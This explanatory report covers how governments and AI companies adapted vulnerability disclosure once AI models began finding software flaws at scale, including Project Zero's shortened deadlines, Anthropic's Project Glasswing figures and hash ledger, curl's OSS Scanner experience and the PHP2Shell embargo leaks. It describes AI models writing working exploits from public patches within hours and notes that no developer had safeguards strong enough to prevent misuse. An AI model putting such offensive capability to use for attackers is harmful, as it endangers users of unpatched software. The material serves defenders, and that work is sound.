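# Government and industry guidance for preparing software for widespread AI hacking capabilities

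## How software flaws are reported and patched, and what AI changed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not allow. Developers usually fix it with a patch, which is a change to the code. Until recently, finding flaws was slow because human experts, even with automated testing tools, had to sort real problems from false alarms by hand. In 2026 AI models began to find serious flaws in large numbers. Governments, AI companies and industry alliances responded with guidance, orders and programmes that aim to get flaws reported and fixed before attackers have the same tools. These efforts build on practices developed when flaws were hard to find.

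### From discovery to an installed patch

In a hypothetical case, an open-source library that decodes image files has two volunteer maintainers, who are responsible for its code. A browser company, a phone maker and a hospital scanner manufacturer have built the library into their products. Six years ago, one of the maintainers wrote a line of code that miscalculates how much memory a certain kind of damaged image needs. An attacker can run their own code on a device by getting it to open such an image.

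An attacker who found the mistake during those six years would have a zero-day, a flaw that becomes known to someone who could use it before a patch exists. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, cites an earlier measurement that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public.

In the invented case, a security researcher finds the line first and builds a damaged image that crashes the library, which proves that the flaw is real. On day 0, the researcher sends the maintainers a private report. The volunteers then triage it, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and how soon they must fix it. This step causes delay because the report joins a queue. Maintainers have faced a flood of poor AI-written reports, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the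 AI company's effort to find flaws in important software. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send even its checked reports more slowly.

Suppose the volunteers release a corrected version on day 47. The patch has to remove the cause of the flaw and keep every legitimate image readable, which can be difficult. About 7% of the security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely in a study of 4,080 fixes that Lbath and colleagues cite.

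On day 47 hardly any user is safer, because the browser company, the phone maker and the scanner manufacturer must each adopt the new version of the library, test it and ship an update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, called this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which project received the report and when the deadline expires. The announcement contains no technical details, but companies that use the project's code then know to watch for a fix.

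The last step is getting the patch onto users' computers. Lbath and colleagues note that in large organisations, it can take more than half a year for 90% of computers to receive a patch for client software. Automatic updating helps, but less than one might hope. In one measurement they cite, silent updates took 27 days to patch half of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

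### The 90-day clock

The researcher in this example followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details only after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period in which only selected parties know of the flaw is called the embargo.

Deadlines came later. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software makers set the timing, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Evidence also grew that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, so a slow fix could leave users open to attack even if the researcher kept quiet. Google (2015) made the same argument when it extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the rest of the company. It pointed to Yahoo's 90-day policy and the 120-day policy of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers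 and reports them. Software makers responded, and by July 2025 Project Zero counted 95.5% of the flaws it had reported as fixed under deadline, with 95 out of 2,131 published before users had a patch.

From 2021, Project Zero gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch before publishing the details. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a flaw is patched on day 47 and the details are published on day 77. On 13 November 2026, the team dropped the installation period. Under the new rule, called "Full 90" in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), it publishes the details 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not the flaw has been patched. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

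| Rule | Patch released on day 47 | Patch released on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Details on day 77, 30 days after the patch | Details on day 113, 30 days after the patch |
| Full 90 (from 13 November 2026) | Details on day 90, 43 days after the patch | Details on day 90, 7 days after the patch |
| Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Details on day 60, 13 days after the patch | Details on day 60, 23 days before the patch |
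| Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) | Details on day 30, 17 days before the patch | Details on day 30, 53 days before the patch |

Under the first step, Full 90, a maker that patches within 60 days gets at least as long before publication as it did under the old rule. The schedule becomes harder to meet in February 2027, and by 2028 the volunteers with the image library would have to cut their 47 days by more than a third to release a patch before publication. Silvanovich says the schedule is gradual because software makers told the team that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes, and that some makers might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Flaws already under attack fall under a separate Google policy, which Project Zero describes as a seven-day deadline. Other finders still allow time for users to install a patch before they publish.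 Anthropic follows the more common convention of publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if one arrives early.

The main objection to any disclosure deadline is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero used to answer that turning one of its reports into a dependable attack took so much skill and work that anyone able to do it could find other flaws themselves. AI has weakened that answer by making such attacks easier to build. The newer argument for deadlines is that keeping a flaw secret now protects users less, because attackers are more likely to find it themselves before it is published.

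It is hard to estimate how often someone else will find the same flaw during an embargo. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance of a second discovery within 90 days would be under 2%, and a long embargo would add little risk. But that estimate dates from when people, rather than AI, searched for flaws. Linux maintainers have stopped assuming that rediscovery is rare, and they ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

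### What a patch tells an attacker

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program, because the lines that differ show where the mistake was. In the image library, the day 47 patch adds a check on one number. Anyone who reads the patch can tell that the old version didn't check that number, and therefore what kind of image will break every phone and scanner that still contains the old version. With open-source software, the change often appears in a public code repository before any product includes it. Project Zero has long treated a public source-code patch as equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody has marked it as a security fix.

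Users' safety after a patch therefore depends on how long an attacker needs to turn the changed lines into an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. If a phone maker takes two weeks to ship its update, owners who update promptly are protected when the exploit takes three weeks to develop, but every phone is exposed for two weeks when it takes an afternoon. Silvanovich now considers zero time from patch to exploitation a reasonable, if imperfect, model of how attackers behave, and gives this as the reason for ending the 30-day installation period, since withholding the details gave a false sense of secrecy.

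Demonstrations support that view. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners, used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. But AI cannot explain most of the drop so far in the time between a patch and the first observed attack. The security company Mandiant estimated that this time averaged 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and had fallen to 5 days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. It estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of 7 days before the patch.

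### CVE numbers, severity scores and the KEV catalog

Most publicly known flaws receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone can refer to each flaw by the same name. Software makers, open-source projects and research groups can become numbering authorities, which assign these numbers. The CVE Program counted more than 400 such authorities in 40 countries at its 25th anniversary.

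A severity score rates how bad a flaw is in itself, from 0 to 10. Under the current versions of the scoring system, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that the score does not measure risk. A critical flaw in a program that nobody can reach from outside may matter less than a medium one in a public web server. In April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every new CVE record and stopped routinely adding its own score where the numbering authority had already given one. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

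The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw is listed if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and there is a clear remedy. Failed attacks count as evidence, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a demonstration does not. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that first tied federal patching to the catalog, justified the list by saying that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, but had used 42% of those on the day of disclosure. Because flaws are listed only after an attack, the catalog cannot warn the first victims. In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the order with one that adds other factors: how exposed a system is, whether attackers can automate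 the exploit, and how much damage a successful attack allows.

### Finding, exploiting and repairing

How a developer releases an AI model determines who can use its hacking ability. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off. A restricted model is a closed model that the developer offers only to vetted users. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot take it back. The preparation window is the time between a hacking ability appearing in a closed model and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can use this time to act before the ability is available to everyone.

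"Hacking ability" also covers several skills that AI may not acquire at the same time. For the image library, finding the flaw means identifying the line that is actually wrong. Writing an exploit means producing an image that gives the attacker control of the phone, which is much harder than producing one that crashes it. Writing a correct patch is a separate skill. A patch that rejected all large images would stop the attack and might pass the library's own tests, but it would also prevent the hospital from opening its scans.

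Lbath and colleagues separately assess AI's ability to find a flaw, prove it (with an exploit or some other demonstration), patch it and check the patch. They consider how much of each task people still had to do and what share of the results held up, and they credit AI with a level of independence only when most results did. Their evidence comes from a collection of 53,057 sources, which AI agents searched and scored before two of the researchers reviewed every step.

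In early 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps that people set, such as drafting a fix for a scanner's alert. Later that year, the first agents planned the whole search themselves and found previously unknown flaws. By mid-2025, agents could find and prove flaws in a given program without human help. One of them, XBOW, submitted its findings through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports, and the companies judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. In May 2026, Mythos Preview reached expert accuracy on code that specialists and automated tools had already examined for years. Checks confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings assessed. Within months, open-weight models could also find and prove flaws.

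AI patching came slightly later. By October 2025 CodeMender, a Google agent, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and by September 2026 only 0.53% of fixes from a production system at OpenAI were being rolled back. The rollback rate does not quite measure how many patches were correct, since an incomplete fix may give nobody a reason to withdraw it. Lbath and colleagues found that repair is the least measured part of the field. The accuracy figures for finding flaws measure how often a reported flaw is real, but not how many flaws the model missed, so a clean scan does not establish that a program is safe.

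### The scarce step moves from finding to fixing

By May 2026 Anthropic was saying that software security, once limited by how fast flaws could be found, was now limited by how fast they could be verified, disclosed and patched. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero's researchers now find several flaws a week in targets where they once found a few a year, and that negotiating with the makers over each one is fast becoming unmanageable.

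Public records show the same surge. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July through October 2026. Where they could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Of the credits given for finding flaws, 70% went to people or groups who had never received one. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of records in each quarter name an AI system as the finder, but most records name no tool, so AI's real share is unknown and probably larger.

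Repair has not sped up to match the rise in reports. In a sample of Zero Day Initiative cases, the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. Whether a flaw gets fixed at all seems to depend heavily on how it is reported. Outside maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of reports from programmes that selected them carefully, but only 5 to 26% of those that arrived in bulk. The programmes also differ in what they search and in how serious their findings are, so bulk delivery may not fully explain the gap. The problem is not new. An automated tester of the Linux kernel that predates language models had 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days. AI has greatly increased the number of reports that can go unfixed. Companies that scan their own code do better, and three of them reported shipping many times more fixes than before.

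Attackers do not yet appear to be moving faster. For flaws added to the KEV catalog within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled more flaws, and worse ones, without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet be using these models at scale or in ways that the catalogs capture. The records are not yet good enough to tell which explanation is right.

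## Project Glasswing: bulk reporting of AI-found flaws to open-source projects

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave selected organisations access to the model, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic called this effort Project Glasswing. It also ran the model on open-source code and reported thousands of suspected flaws to the maintainers. It publishes running totals that show how far these flaws have progressed towards a patch.

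### Why Anthropic withheld the model

The launch partners were cloud and software companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), device and chip makers (Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom), network and security companies (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the open-source security initiatives Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits cover running the model, which can find flaws and draft patches, but not the time maintainers spend checking the results.

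Anthropic argued that many flaws had survived for years only because few people had the skill to find them, and that AI was removing this protection. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some of them might release their models carelessly. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. The company had also said in May that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Safeguards are difficult to design because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. Withholding the model could therefore only give defenders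 more time, and the value of that time depends on how many patches reach users before other developers catch up.

### The promised recommendations

At the launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. It also said it would work with leading security organisations on practical recommendations, which might cover disclosure, software updates, and automated triage and patching. Anthropic published the report on 22 May, 45 days after the launch.

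Anthropic has only partly kept its promise of recommendations. Three days after the launch, it published *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), which its own security and research staff wrote and which it called an initial set of recommendations. In June the company was still working on best practices for reporting flaws to open-source maintainers, and it appears to have published no joint recommendations with security organisations by early December.

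The April guidance tells organisations to patch everything in the KEV catalog immediately and to rank the remaining flaws with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a daily estimate of how likely attackers are to use each flaw in the next 30 days. For software that faces the internet, Anthropic recommends installing a patch within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. It also warns that exploits can appear within hours of a patch, so this can mean updating within about a day of the patch's release. Anthropic considers a two-week approval cycle a security risk in itself. It advises organisations to decide in advance who may approve an emergency change, and to automate installation and restarts wherever they can accept the risk of an outage.

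Security teams should also plan for about ten times as many findings. AI can help them remove duplicates, estimate which systems a flaw exposes and draft fixes. Anthropic advises companies to scan their own code with the kind of model an attacker would use. They should begin with code that handles untrusted input, checks permissions or faces the internet, and set aside engineers' time for repairs.

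Some of the advice would help even when no patch arrives in time. Anthropic favours defences that hold however long an attacker persists, such as hardware security keys, credentials that expire quickly, and services that accept connections only from specified callers. Measures that only make an attack tedious, such as codes sent by text message, offer less protection against software that can keep trying indefinitely. For small organisations without security staff, Anthropic considers automatic updates the most effective single step. In May it added that software makers should shorten their patch cycles and press users harder to update from versions with known flaws, though it acknowledged that this advice was not new.

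The guidance is stricter for people who report flaws to others. A human should verify each report and be willing to sign it. The report should trace the flaw through the code, include a working demonstration and a proposed patch, and state in its first line whether AI was involved. If the maintainer declines the report, the person who sent it should accept that decision. Anthropic has since sent most of its own reports without independent human review.

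### The results of May 2026

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their software. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. The 10,000 total is hard to assess because Anthropic did not explain how each partner had checked and rated its findings. Anthropic withheld most details, saying they would endanger users who had not yet received patches.

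Mozilla's figure is more reliable because it counts flaws that were fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the better model, since Mozilla may have put more effort into searching one version than the other.

Anthropic described its method more fully for the open-source work. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects, reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then examined 1,752 of the 6,202, trying to reproduce each flaw and rating its severity again. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of real flaws in 28% of the sample.

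Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code. That estimate depends on the unchecked findings resembling the 1,752 checked ones, which Anthropic did not describe as a random sample.

By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said patches took two weeks on average, but that average probably reflects the quickest repairs, since 455 flaws were still open. Companies patched their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, used it with another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies could change their code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure.

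### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the open-source findings from when the model first flags a possible flaw to when a fix is released. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to an open-source security mailing list that the dashboard's text uses "disclosed" to mean reported privately to a maintainer. The table gives the figures Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November, with definitions partly from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

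| Stage | Findings | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw from Claude models, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings the firms judged real, including duplicates and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Private reports that followed the firms' check |
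| Reported directly | 3,225 | Private reports without that independent check |
| Total reported | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, sent to 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which Anthropic knows of a fix released after its report |

The 629 patches amount to less than 2% of all candidates but 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers. Most candidates have never reached anyone who could fix them.

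Much of the delay occurs before a maintainer hears of a flaw. The firms have reviewed about one in six candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, yet Anthropic lists only 1,862 reports made after their review. Some of the other confirmed findings are duplicates or fall outside what a project considers a security problem. But Anthropic says many real flaws have not been reported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

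The 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to findings that the firms reviewed, and it counts a flaw as valid even when someone else had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to act. Nobody independent has checked the 3,225 direct reports in the same way, so they may include false positives. Some maintainers asked for unreviewed reports, but Anthropic's description suggests that others received them without asking. Anthropic counts any response as an acknowledgement, so an acknowledged report may still be wrong.

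Anthropic probably undercounts patches. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the change, partly with Claude, and can miss it. Its definition of a patch also excludes fixes that arrived before the report. False reports never lead to a patch, so they lower the share of reports that are patched even when maintainers have done nothing wrong. A counted patch may also not have reached many users. Anthropic still considers patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact than confirmed findings.

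In May, Anthropic explained the small number of patches partly by the age of its reports, most of which were less than 90 days old. By 2 November, however, all 1,596 reports it had sent by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those early reports, about six in ten would still have no known fix. The share actually unfixed depends on how many of the early reports were false, duplicated or fixed without Anthropic noticing, but the age of the reports can no longer explain it. Anthropic's other explanation, that its reports add to the load on already overworked maintainers, fits the later figures better.

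### Committing to a finding without revealing it

Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unpatched flaw, but outsiders cannot check its claims without them. It partly addresses this problem with hashes. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the document changes the string, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string.

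For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes a structured document with the project's name, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings made so far. It computes a hash of the document with the standard function SHA-3-512 and lists it in a public ledger, which at first shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic has notified the maintainer, it adds the report's status and the severity ratings. When the disclosure period closes, it names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the original document. Anyone can then check that Anthropic has not altered the document since publishing the hash, by computing the hash again and comparing it with the one in the ledger.

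This prevents Anthropic from quietly making an old finding look more serious or rewriting it after someone else publishes a similar flaw. It also makes mistakes harder to hide, because the hash of a withdrawn finding stays in the ledger. On 2 November the ledger held 7,349 entries.

A matching hash proves only that the description is unchanged. It does not prove that the flaw is real or when Anthropic found it. The dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider needs an old copy of the ledger for independent evidence of timing. Most of the 37,966 candidates have no entry in the ledger.

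### OSS Scanner and unreviewed reports

By October 2026, human checking had become the main limit on how many flaws Anthropic could report. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which avoids this limit. Projects that join get free periodic scans and receive the model's reports without human review.

A core maintainer applies on behalf of a project, and Anthropic decides case by case. It favours established projects with many users or heavy exposure to attack. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service suits projects that already keep up with verified reports rated high or critical. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control, how the project rates severity and what kinds of patches would be useful. They can also pause the reports or leave the service.

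Unreviewed findings carry no compulsory 90-day deadline (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). If Anthropic later validates a finding through its ordinary process, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers. Volunteers therefore don't have to race a deadline for a flaw that may not exist, but a real flaw can stay open with no publication date until someone confirms it.

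To test an early version, Anthropic had professional security testers assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. It reported that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov especially valued working exploits because engineers can use them to verify a flaw immediately.

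The curl project, whose software transfers data over the internet, had a more mixed experience. On 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner had rated one vulnerability medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described what the maintainers concluded after several days' work:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
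|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, and Stenberg judged their quality high. He complained that the scanner labeled too many bugs as vulnerabilities and that the reports were too long. The project had recently raised its own threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which partly explains the low confirmation rate. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still open. curl might reconsider taking part if later findings are equally trivial.

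The results from curl and from Anthropic's test are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, while all but one of curl's were rated low. The testers also applied Anthropic's criteria, whereas the curl maintainers asked whether an attacker could plausibly gain anything. Most of a scanner's findings can therefore be accurate and still leave volunteers with weeks of work that makes users only slightly safer.

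### Disputes over openness, numbers and access

In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), called the project a public relations success and objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and thought it was a big problem that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding details. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. The answer depends on whether public models can reproduce its findings.

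Anthropic had already argued that publishing details early would put users at risk. The hash ledger and the growing list of published flaws partly answer the objection for open-source code, but they do not help outsiders check the 10,000 flaws found by partners. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what those partners could share. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic later allowed them to share findings with other security teams, regulators and the public. Anthropic said partners had originally asked for the confidentiality and that it had changed the rules as the programme matured.

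In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, checked the public records nearly five months after the launch. The ledger then had 2,736 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. The separate lists of published advisories did not match the ledger either. Anthropic names flaws only after the disclosure period, which explains why the public lists are shorter than its totals, but not why the ledger had fewer than half as many fixes as the dashboard.

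Garrity cited the number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's confirmation rate, which was then 91.4%. The withdrawals are weak evidence for this, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it duplicates a known problem or when an edit gives it a new hash. However, on 2 November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of one another, which supports the wider complaint about its bookkeeping.

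The evidence that Claude overrates severity is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The outside firms' results in May also suggested overrating. Overrating matters because volunteers use severity to decide which reports to read first. Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expected more such cases as findings wait for review.

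Another objection is that only trusted partners get the model. The programmer Willison welcomed a large investment in defence but called the restricted release bad news for everyone else. Organisations outside the programme benefit when partners fix shared software, but they cannot use the model to check their own code. If they are slow to install a patch, attackers can study it for clues to the flaw they have yet to fix.

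Anthropic replied that it was widening access as fast as it safely could. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. In August it opened scans with a newer model, Mythos 5, to more defenders, and TNW (2026) reported a further $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching flaws in widely used projects. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

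## Disclosing a single grave flaw: PHP in October 2026 and internet cryptography in December 2026

Project Glasswing deals with thousands of flaws, and the maintainers of the affected software can usually fix each one and release the patch themselves. But some flaws affect so much of the internet that many companies must act almost at once, and warning them all in advance could cause a leak. Two cases in late 2026 raised this problem. In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind most websites, patched two critical flaws that AI had helped to find. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

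### Two months of secrecy over PHP

In June 2026, OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, a programme with the security company Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software. At the launch, OpenAI promised in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that security engineers would review findings before maintainers saw them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the partners found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports to 19 projects.

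In August, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. The cloud security company Wiz independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October. The flaws, later called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run their own code on a web server without logging in. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run PHP, but that figure is an upper limit on the share that were exposed. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) points out that an attack may work under one way of running PHP and fail under another.

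The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays developers to maintain the language, had found one of the flaws in 2024, two years before the two months of coordination. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the developers could not agree on a fix and the work stalled for months. The foundation blamed the way the project is organised and asked companies that rely on PHP to fund its security. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* credited the AI-assisted researchers with turning the old bug into working exploits in two weeks.

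PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes. OpenAI, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and other partners contributed research and technical help, and prepared protections to put in place before the flaws were made public. These probably included firewall rules, which block malicious requests before they reach a website, since OpenAI later cited such rules as an example of what early notice allows. The partners tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready because AI models can quickly write exploits for a new flaw. Krazit (2026) judged in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they almost succeeded.

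Secrecy broke down in the last few days. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that information then leaked one day before the scheduled release. In one leak, a forum user who did not know about the restrictions broke the embargo by accident and later admitted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Many website owners took their sites offline while they waited for the patches.

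The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard had shipped fixes to its customers early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up and that the decision was wrong. With any software, shipping a fix early to one company's customers protects them but gives attackers a patch to study while everyone else is still exposed.

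On 21 October, PHP released the fixes in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale soon afterwards, and that many servers were still running outdated versions. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that the update had worked. Even a correctly installed package may leave a server exposed, because an old PHP process can keep running until someone restarts it.

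Amazon was unsure whether the attack attempts it saw before publication had worked on real systems, and Syed and Khan found no basis for saying that the attackers used AI. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The October attempts are consistent with that claim, since Calif made its discovery in August, but earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

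### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI turned the PHP response into a general plan for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covered how the company reports flaws to software makers and open-source maintainers. The new plan also covers reporting to the other organisations that need time to prepare. The table is based on Zorz (2026), *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

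| Stage | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | They confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws. |
| 2 | Organisations that need a head start | Distributors adapt the fix to older versions, hosting companies test temporary protections and security companies write firewall rules. |
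| 3 | Governments | Responders bring in officials. For PHP these came from CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and other countries. |
| 4 | More distributors, service providers and operators | Maintainers widen the circle once the fix and the publication plan are firm. |
| 5 | Everyone | After the patch ships, responders publish guidance and help operators install it. |

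Maintainers make the final decision about who learns of the flaw early. They consider whether an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. They should treat comparable organisations alike. Each recipient gets only the information its job requires. One company may need the traces an attack leaves in network logs, while another may need a working exploit to test its defences.

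The responders reconsider the schedule if attackers start using the flaw, information leaks, a public code change reveals the problem or slow repairs put users at greater risk. Three of these happened or may have happened with PHP: attempts to exploit the flaw began on 17 October, information leaked before the release and Chainguard shipped fixes early. But a trigger such as exploitation helps only if someone recognises the attack in time and the participants agree on what they are seeing, and Lorenc and the foundation disagreed.

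OpenAI left open how long embargoes should last, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and how to fix old versions that no longer get security updates. The last question affects many PHP users because the October release covered only four version series. OpenAI also asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to break into and patch systems that they own or may lawfully manage but can no longer log in to. In the long run, it imagines a service that continuously scans the whole internet and either alerts site owners or patches their systems automatically. Such a service would be a powerful tool for attack if someone else took control of it.

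### Who gains from early notice, and who can leak it

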